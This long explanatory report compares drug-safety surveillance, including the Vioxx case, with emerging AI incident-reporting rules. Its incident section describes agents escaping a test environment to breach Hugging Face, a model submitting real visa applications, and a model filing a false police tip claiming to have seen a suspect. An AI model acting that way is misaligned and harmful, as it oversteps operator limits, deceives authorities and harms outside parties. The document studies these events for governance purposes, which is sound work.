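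Researchers estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants given a first dose, and the FDA added the finding to the label in 2013. The main trial had roughly 70,000 infants, half of them vaccinated, so only about half an extra case would have been expected in it. The study design used for the estimate works well for sudden harms soon after a dose, but it would be little use for a cancer that develops over ten years.

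Regulators want to check the data repeatedly as they come in, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If analysts test accumulating data ten times, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk is about 19%. Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold at each check so that the risk over the whole series stays at 5%. The stricter threshold also means that a real harm takes somewhat longer to detect.

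Large databases also make biased results look precise. In 2014, Schuemie and colleagues proposed measuring the bias with negative controls, which are drugs that researchers are confident don't cause the harm being studied. Researchers run the same analysis on dozens of these drugs. If the analysis were unbiased, the estimated risk ratios would differ from 1 only by chance.

Suppose they cluster around 1.3 instead, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale. Now the drug under investigation gets a ratio of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.1. An ordinary test divides ln 1.5 by 0.1 and gets 4.1, which looks like overwhelming evidence. The calibrated test measures the distance from 1.3 and includes the extra spread:

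z = (ln 1.5 − ln 1.3) / √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.64

A drug with no effect would produce a result at least this far from 1.3 about half the time. When Schuemie and colleagues applied the method to published drug safety studies, they estimated that at least 54% of the statistically significant findings would no longer be significant. The correction depends on the negative controls having the same biases as the drug under investigation, which is hard to verify.

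Active surveillance has added to spontaneous reporting but has not replaced it. The FDA's *2022 Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology (OSE) Annual Report* describes using both methods to detect and assess risks. The *BMJ* study found relevant Sentinel assessments for only four of the 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and none of the four supported the FDA's action. Many DARWIN EU studies measure how common a disease is or how doctors use a drug, which gives regulators the background rates they need to judge a report.

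### Algorithmovigilance

Some medical researchers have proposed monitoring AI in the same way. In 2021 Peter Embi, a medical informatics specialist, suggested the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a programme. It proposes that evaluation continue after approval, in new hospitals and with new patients, and that patients as well as staff be able to report errors. A report would include the version of the system, the other software involved and the events that led up to the error, in standard terms so that hospitals could compare cases.

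They also propose an AI counterpart to stopping a drug and giving it again. Investigators would try to reproduce the error, then change or remove one part of the system at a time to find which part caused it. This should be easier with AI than with drugs, because a developer can send a model the same question a thousand times without hurting anyone. Reproducing an error is harder when it arose over weeks of conversation with one person.

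Finally, Balendran and colleagues want each system to come with a table of known adverse events, sorted by seriousness and frequency. Drug leaflets have such tables, in which a "common" reaction affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. But case reports alone aren't enough to calculate those frequencies.

### Applying the method to general-purpose AI

To build a two-by-two table for general-purpose models, an analyst would need to define an event, an exposure and a comparator. The event might be a chatbot encouraging someone to harm themselves, and it would need a standard code, as jaundice has in MedDRA. To identify the exposure, a report would have to name the model, its version and the product through which the person used it, because a company that builds a product on a model can change how the model behaves. The comparator could be other developers' models or the previous version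 of the same model.

Other models may be a poor comparator. The European Medicines Agency explains that disproportionality relies on a diverse set of other products, most of which don't cause the event. There are only a few leading AI developers, and they train their models in similar ways. If all their models encouraged self-harm equally often, every PRR would be close to 1 and none would raise an alert. A version of confounding by indication would also occur, since a companionship app probably attracts more lonely people than a coding app.

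Comparing a model with its own earlier version avoids some of these problems. Drug regulators similarly watch for a sudden increase in reports on one product, which can point to a manufacturing fault or a new pattern of abuse.

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) argues that nearly all public data on AI incidents lack the denominator needed to interpret an increase in reports. If reported harms double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them more or reporting more. He makes an exception for self-driving cars, because regulators can count the miles they drive and calculate crashes per million miles. In hiring, by contrast, nearly every large US employer uses software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many decisions AI has influenced.

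Even with good records, someone has to choose what to divide the number of harms by to get a rate. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers the number of model outputs, of decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and of patient visits during which an AI system was active. Suppose a hospital records 10 harms in a month with 200,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 visits. The rate is 1 in 20,000 outputs, 1 in 500 decisions or 1 in 100 visits. Showing that the AI caused the harms would also require a comparison with care that didn't use it.

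### What usage logs could supply, and what they miss

Developers that run their own models can use their logs to count the users and conversations for each version, which gives them a denominator. They can also search conversations for harmful responses that nobody reported. They can give a new version to a randomly chosen 5% of users while the rest keep the old one, so that apart from the version, the two groups differ only by chance. Drug regulators almost never get a randomised comparison of that size after approval.

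In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Regulators can learn from this how many people at risk are talking to the model, which they couldn't learn from any incident database. The estimate doesn't measure whether the model made anyone better or worse, and outsiders couldn't check it because only OpenAI had the conversations.

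Searching logs for rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose a dangerous response occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a classifier (software that labels conversations) catches 90% of these conversations but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among ten million conversations, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct, so the developer would need people or a second, more accurate system to check at least a sample of the flagged conversations.

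Logs are least useful when the harm happens outside the conversation. Someone may ask a chatbot about chest pain, receive calm and plausible advice to rest, and die at home that night. In the developer's logs, this looks the same as a conversation with a satisfied user who had no more questions. A fraudster's request for a polite letter from a bank may also look harmless, and the victim who receives the letter isn't a user. A security flaw in code that a model wrote may go unnoticed for a year. When people use a model through another company's product, the developer may see the requests without learning what the company did with the answers. Open-weight models running on private machines have no central logs to search.

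Sentinel can find some harms of this kind because an insurer's records contain both the prescription and the later hospital admission. For AI, the developer has the conversation records and the hospital has the admission records, usually with nothing to connect them. Linking them would mean matching people's private conversations to their medical records. A distributed query could keep each set of records with its owner, but someone would still have to establish that a particular user was a particular patient, and few users would expect or welcome that. The developer will learn of many of these harms only if someone reports them.

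## How does incident reporting for frontier AI compare?

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. California has imposed a similar requirement since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The US federal government has published voluntary practices. All of these cover a narrower range of events than drug and device reporting, and some of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 fell outside the mandatory rules.

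### The rules

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | National authorities, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | Not routine | Set by member states |
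| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Not routine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summary | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
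| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| US federal practices (October 2026) | Organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents | Control incidents and near misses | None | Affected parties, then two federal agencies | Where appropriate, as early as feasible | None |

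Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses like hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before those dates.

For frontier models, the relevant reporting duty is now Article 55, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, does. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". The law firm BCLP says the shortest deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers must report a death to the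 AI Office within 10 days and other serious harms within 15. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Developers that haven't signed the Code still have to report, but without a fixed deadline.

Article 73 has the same deadlines as the EU's device regulation (15, 10 and 2 days), and lawmakers evidently copied other rules too. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online edition of the law as it stood in July 2026, a company may meet the deadline with an incomplete report and finish it later. The company must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could spoil an investigation. The device regulation has both rules in nearly the same words. For AI inside a medical device, the maker reports injuries under the device rules and uses Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental rights.

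But the AI Act does not require providers to report near misses. In the EU, a medical device maker must report an incident that led, or might have led, to death or serious harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers only an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. If software that handles emergency calls sends an ambulance to the wrong town and a dispatcher notices in time to prevent harm, the provider does not have to report it.

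California's threshold is higher still. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
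- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A drug regulator that collected reports only of harm on that scale would have missed the 15 infants who had blocked bowels after receiving the RotaShield vaccine.

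Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature, which gives California something like a Yellow Card scheme for the most serious incidents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that these reports are exempt from public-records requests and that the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymised annual summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027.

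### How a control incident differs from an adverse event

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while companies train or test AI agents. These are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by using websites or running software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, produced the practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies call such systems "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.

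The practices introduce a new category, the control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes this as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control near miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

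Adverse events are defined by harm, while control incidents are defined by what the agent did. If a man with chest pain dies after a chatbot advises him to rest, his death is an adverse event, whether or not the advice made a difference. It isn't a control incident, because the chatbot did what its operator built it to do. An agent that leaves its test environment but affects nothing outside it has caused no adverse event, though it may well have caused a control incident.

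The two terms also treat cause differently. Drug companies have to report harms whatever they think the cause was. A developer has to decide that an agent's actions were significant and that nobody instructed them before it can classify them as a control incident. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the practices treat the action as instructed, so the attack isn't mainly a control incident. This distinction helps engineers, since hijacking and spontaneous misbehaviour need different fixes. It is less useful for collecting reports, because the developer may not know which happened until it has investigated.

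### Testing the rules on the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that should have been isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

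Two of the events that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October were much smaller. In the first, the company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

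In the second, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One Philadelphia police page described an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that investigators had never received it.

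| Incident | Event | Developer identified it | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July | Victim already knew; OpenAI notified EU authorities, date unclear |
| Visa forms | May and August | Unclear | State Department, by 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police, 7 October; public, 9 October |

Of the three, only the Hugging Face breach plainly belongs to a category that a mandatory rule covers. In the EU it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the Code's five-day deadline would have been 25 July if OpenAI first learned of its agents' role on 20 July. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI. That is unsurprising, because most of the state's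 definition depends on death, injury or catastrophe. Developers may therefore not have to report a mass intrusion by their own agents if nobody is hurt, though they must report a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury.

The visa forms and the false tip injured nobody and disrupted no infrastructure, so they would not meet the EU's or California's definition. They look like control incidents under the federal practices, but those practices appeared a week after Anthropic's report and are not binding. Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, relays Anthropic's account that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not expressly prohibit submitting forms, so the tip counts as a breach of the operator's limits only because the federal definition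 includes implicit limits.

Reporting deadlines in the EU and California, like those for drug reports, start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't limit how long it can take to detect one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) quotes the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip. For the first 72 days it did not know what its model had done, and the nine days it then took to tell the police would have satisfied a 15-day rule. Starting the deadline at awareness makes sense for a drug company, which has to wait until a doctor or patient contacts it. An AI developer runs its own tests and keeps its own logs, so a rule could reasonably require it to check them for incidents.

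Other developers were also slow. The TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one breach and that Google took about four months to confirm another. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, and puts the true number at over 80. The higher figure is his own tally, and his company sells security services, but even the lower figure suggests that the three cases above were not isolated.

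### How much should developers have to report?

Proposals for a better system differ on how many kinds of incident it should cover. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems in health, transport and digital security and compared the design of 11 systems. They recommend that developers at first be required to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Users and companies that build on the models could report anything else voluntarily. Their main reason is that broad criteria could bring an agency so many trivial or inconsistent reports that it overlooks the important ones. They would widen the criteria once the agency had learned to handle the reports it received, and would write periodic reviews or expiry dates into the law.

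Their "narrow" core still includes security breaches that pose a clear public risk, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's law did not cover.

GovAI would go further and make near misses reportable, along with incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts any event that caused harm or could have as an incident. One reason to collect near misses is that they are more common than disasters. Suppose an agent can cause serious damage only if three safeguards all fail, and each fails independently in 1 of every 100 test runs. In 100,000 runs, a developer should expect about 30 cases in which exactly two fail but only 0.1 in which all three do, so someone who collects only disasters will most likely have nothing to study. If 300 near misses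 occur instead of 30, the safeguards are not independent, and the risk of all three failing is probably much higher than calculated.

The objection about noise is weaker for this kind of report than for drug reports. EudraVigilance receives thousands of reports a day. Even the Mitiga co-founder's higher count is about 80 agent incidents in four months, from a handful of companies with engineers who can describe what happened. An agency could read every one. The number would grow quickly if developers had to report every time a safeguard blocked an agent, so the near-miss category needs a minimum threshold, perhaps the failure of at least one safeguard. The objection is stronger for reports from users, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and a public form for any harm they suspect would fill up just as the drug databases have.

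Gailmard and colleagues concede that an agency would also need usage figures to interpret the reports. The agency could ask developers for them, but none of the rules in the table is designed around collecting them.

### Evidence and attribution

A drug safety assessor usually works from a few lines of text about a patient who may be impossible to trace. An AI developer can hand over much more if it has kept the records. GovAI wants the law to specify what developers must preserve. According to National Law Review's summary, the federal practices list model weights, intermediate versions saved during training, test environments, tamper-resistant logs and actions that a safeguard blocked. Investigators could use these to rerun the incident. The same material may include personal data that privacy law requires companies to delete, so a duty to preserve it needs a time limit.

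GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to establish which agent took an action and whose agent it was. The Philadelphia tip had no name or contact details, and the police didn't know that it came from an AI model until Anthropic told them. A patient who falls ill knows which drugs they have been taking, but someone affected by an agent's actions may see only an odd form or an unfamiliar login, and can't report the developer without knowing who it is.

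### Candour, cost and liability

The more candid an incident report is, the more it can hurt the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a record of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A law firm's article in National Law Review advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, so that legal privilege protects the findings. A company that follows this advice may well satisfy the reporting rules with a report that contains little detail and keep the more informative findings private.

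Both GovAI and Gailmard and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and honestly. It is modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. In return, the regulator generally won't suspend their licences over those mistakes. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Gailmard and colleagues would withhold the protection from anyone guilty of wilful negligence or misconduct.

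Safe harbours for those who report incidents may not work as well for AI companies as they do for pilots. An aviation regulator can promise not to take away a pilot's licence, but no single agency can protect a developer from lawsuits, bad publicity and rivals. A broad safe harbour could also let a careless company escape liability by confessing. It would be safer to protect only the report, not the conduct it describes, so that an injured person could still sue but would have to prove the case from other evidence. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests also having developers pay a deposit, which they would get back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends only trial schemes for safe harbours, which seems right given how little anyone knows about their effect on large companies.

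Industry's objections are mostly about timing and precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis and against rules under which sharing information with other companies could accidentally trigger a duty to report. The warnings are in slides for a May 2026 workshop, which appear as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The EU has largely answered the first objection by accepting an incomplete report and asking for the analysis later. The second is more serious, because companies might share less if every exchange created a legal risk. Several of the forum's members have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government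 Notifications* (2025).

Governments also need money and staff to read the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, now part of NIST under another name, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. To save money and avoid duplication, they propose sending reports to agencies that already run such systems. Failures of medical AI would go to the FDA, and failures of AI in aircraft would go to the aviation system. They also suggest enlisting universities. In a partnership called RADAR, which began in 1998, academics investigated suspected drug reactions themselves and found some dangers of cancer drugs and blood thinners sooner than the FDA did alone.

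### What the US is building

On 9 October 2026, the day of Anthropic's report, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian news report that relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that companies are supposed to notify whoever was affected. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Hoefer, writing in early November, describes this process as still being developed. Until the government defines an incident, a deadline and a penalty, companies can decide for themselves what "immediately" requires.

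The task force has a broader remit than the October practices because it covers attacks on models as well as stray agents. Neither is designed to collect reports of ordinary harms to users. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the practices also neglect outside organisations, even though about half of the incidents he describes reached an outside party. His objection is only partly fair. The practices ask developers to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines with them, but they offer much less help to organisations that want to detect stray agents themselves.

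NIST may eventually fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is revising its general guidance on incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Those incidents would be closer to adverse events than anything covered by the October practices, though the guidance would still be voluntary.

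California could move sooner, as it published recommendations for AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026. Varona (2026) says they include security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. These are proposals, so SB 53's threshold still applies. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, so if the task force produces a binding one, developers may be able to meet state and federal requirements with a single report.

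## Why did Vioxx stay on sale for five years?

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which raised the risk of heart attacks, was on sale from May 1999 to September 2004. Its withdrawal helped persuade Congress to order what became Sentinel. A large trial pointed to the danger about a year after approval, but most of the delay came afterwards, while Merck and the FDA argued about what the trial meant.

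### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2. But COX-1 also helps blood to clot, and COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots. A drug that blocked only COX-2 might therefore make clots more likely. Researchers knew before approval that Vioxx reduced prostacyclin.

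The FDA approved Vioxx on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then, and the agency saw no increase in heart attacks or strokes among them.

Merck then ran the VIGOR trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. As *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other, with no placebo group. Patients on Vioxx had roughly half as many serious stomach problems as those on naproxen. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published them that November.

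Naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, so Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen had prevented heart attacks, not because Vioxx had caused them. To explain a fivefold difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. There were so few cases that the true ratio could have been as low as 1.7, but even then naproxen would have had to prevent about 41%. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) later pooled 11 observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevented about 14%, and at most 25%.

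The FDA's outside advisers discussed VIGOR in February 2001. That August, Mukherjee (2001) and two colleagues reviewed the published trials and the FDA's files and called for a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart, but none followed. In April 2002, the FDA and Merck added the VIGOR results to the label, but not under "Warnings". Graham (2004) testified that the change did not affect how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

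David Graham, who worked in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, had spent nearly three years studying Vioxx with Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group in California. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that they used the records of 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. In August 2004 they reported that heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths were 3.7 times as common on high-dose Vioxx as on its main rival, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as common on lower doses. Graham told the Senate that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions. He said one of them called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September.

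Eight days later, Merck withdrew Vioxx because of another of its own trials, APPROVe. The trial had 2,587 patients, according to *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), and was meant to test whether three years of Vioxx would stop bowel polyps from returning. Among those taking Vioxx, 3.5% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* converts this difference to one extra case for every 62.5 patients. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference.

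Merck said the risk rose only after 18 months of use. In 2006 NEJM corrected the APPROVe article, and the journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data didn't show shorter courses were safe (NEJM, 2006).

### Why spontaneous reports couldn't settle it

On the day of the withdrawal, a Merck executive said the worldwide adverse event reports had shown nothing of concern. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said it was "almost impossible" to pick out the heart attacks a drug causes from the huge number that happen anyway. Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004) reports both remarks.

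Among older patients in Tennessee's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, about 11.6 in every 1,000 had a heart attack each year. A doctor with 100 such patients would expect about one heart attack a year, and only two or three if all 100 took a drug that slightly more than doubled the risk.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, searched VigiBase to find when an alert would have appeared. The statistic they used crossed its threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when Vioxx was already off the market. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 reports of heart attacks on Vioxx, and 93% of those heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted people to report them. The search may have missed some early reports, though, because its three terms did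 not include plain "myocardial infarction", the medical name for a heart attack.

### Was the evidence clear by the end of 2000?

Jüni and colleagues did a cumulative meta-analysis, which adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the risk after each one. Their analysis covered 18 trials in patients with arthritis or back pain. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials hardly changed it. They concluded that Vioxx should have left the market several years earlier. In the same issue, *The Lancet* took back its earlier praise for Merck's prompt withdrawal of the drug.

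Merck rejected that conclusion, and its own pooled analyses had found either no increase or an increase only in comparisons with naproxen. The objection has some merit, because VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks and earlier trials had shown no sign of a difference. Jüni and colleagues estimated a relative risk of 1.04 against placebo alone, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 3.12. They answered that chance could explain the differences between the results for each comparator. But with so few heart attacks, their test could easily have missed a real difference.

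A later analysis by Ross and colleagues (2009) compared Vioxx with placebo instead of naproxen. It pooled 30 trials with 20,152 patients and counted deaths as well as heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. According to HealthDay, the risk on Vioxx was 2.18 times the risk on placebo by December 2000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The ratio fell to 1.35 by June 2001. By April 2002, when the label changed, it was 1.39 and statistically significant.

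On this evidence, Jüni and colleagues somewhat overstated how clear the case was in 2000. VIGOR did justify a prominent warning and a new trial then. By April 2002, more than two years before the withdrawal, anyone who pooled Merck's placebo-controlled trials would have seen the risk.

### The missing heart attacks

The published VIGOR article reported 17 heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx, but there had been 20. In December 2005, three editors of the journal that published it, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, warned readers in *Expression of Concern* that the data submitted to the journal had left out three cases. Two VIGOR authors had known about those cases more than four months before the article was published.

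Merck replied that the three patients had their heart attacks after the cut-off date for the analysis. But the researchers kept counting stomach problems for another month, which favoured Vioxx, and the article didn't mention that the cut-off dates differed. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the editors had found an earlier draft on a diskette, and that somebody had removed heart attack data from it two days before submission. The authors who didn't work for Merck defended the article.

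Adding the three missing heart attacks raises the relative risk only from 4.25 to 5.0. They mattered more because the article had suggested that the extra heart attacks occurred in people who already had heart trouble and should have been taking aspirin. The three patients were not in that group, so counting them would have given doctors less reason to think Vioxx was safe for everyone else.

The FDA had all 20 cases, so the omission did not mislead it. In February 2001, nearly five years before the journal's warning, the agency posted a review that included them on its website. Anyone who compared the review with the article could have found the discrepancy.

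### What health records could have shown

Several groups have used old health records to estimate how soon active surveillance could have detected the risk. In seven European databases, Patadia and colleagues found a rate ratio of 4.5 by the third quarter of 2000, although it later settled at about 2. They didn't adjust for differences between people who did and didn't take Vioxx. Records reach researchers six months to a year late, so detection in 2001 is more realistic.

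In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) tested two methods of detecting Vioxx's cardiovascular risk in British general practice records. The first compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and needed three years of data to detect the risk. The second, a case-crossover design, compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and needed two years.

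The case-crossover ratio after two years was 3.94, which is probably too high. Prescriptions for a new drug rise quickly, so patients are more likely to be taking it in a later period than in an earlier one, even if the drug is harmless. With all five years of data, the ratio was 1.83. A Danish study that Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite used a related method that corrects for such trends and still found the risk after about 18 months.

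American data give a similar range. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) reports that, in a test on the records of nine US health plans, researchers detected four of five known drug reactions after 13 to 39 months. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals were unusually high by January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. This is weak evidence because they looked at overall admissions, which could have risen for other reasons.

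All these researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 2001, an analyst screening every new drug against every common illness would have had to sort through many false alarms. But the FDA already knew from VIGOR what to look for, so a quick search of health records could have tested Merck's explanation. Graham's study did test it with health records, but took nearly three years.

### How many people were harmed

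In his testimony, Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. The published version, Graham and colleagues' *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), gives 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious coronary heart disease. Graham told the Senate that 30% to 40% of the patients had probably died, which would be about 26,000 to 56,000 people, though people sometimes quote the total number of cases as deaths.

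He did not count cases. He took the increases in risk from VIGOR and APPROVe and applied them to the number of Americans who had used the drug:

extra cases = years of use × usual yearly rate × (relative risk − 1)

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated number of heart attacks caused by Vioxx depends on how common they would have been without it. US pharmacies filled about 107 million prescriptions for the drug. If each lasted a month, that makes 8.9 million years of use. If 10 in every 1,000 users would have had a heart attack each year anyway and Vioxx doubled the risk, it caused about 89,000 extra heart attacks. If the usual rate was 1.45 per 1,000, as in the arthritis trials, it caused about 13,000.

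The estimate also depends on the relative risk. Graham estimated nearly 28,000 cases from his own Kaiser data and called that figure extremely conservative. It came from comparing Vioxx with Celebrex, which blocks the same enzyme and may itself harm the heart. If the risk began only after 18 months, as Merck claimed, the total would be much lower, because many patients took Vioxx for much less time, but the 2006 correction weakened that claim. The true number was probably in the tens of thousands, and nobody can narrow it down much further.

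Worldwide figures are less reliable. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a potential 1.3 million extra cases, which equals the APPROVe rate of 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients applied to 80 million users. But patients in APPROVe took the drug for up to three years, while many of the 80 million took it for a few weeks.

### What caused the delay

Merck reasonably compared Vioxx with naproxen instead of a placebo, because patients with rheumatoid arthritis could hardly go a year without a painkiller. But this choice left two possible explanations for an unexpected result. A third group taking a painkiller with no suspected benefit to the heart would have helped distinguish between them.

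Merck could have settled the question with a trial designed for it. The size of that trial would have depended on whom it enrolled. If 1.45 in 1,000 patients normally had a heart attack each year, as in the arthritis trials, it would have needed about 32,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk within a year. At the higher Tennessee rate, it would have needed about 4,000. Merck's trials mostly excluded people with heart disease, although more than 40% of Vioxx users in Tennessee had a history of it.

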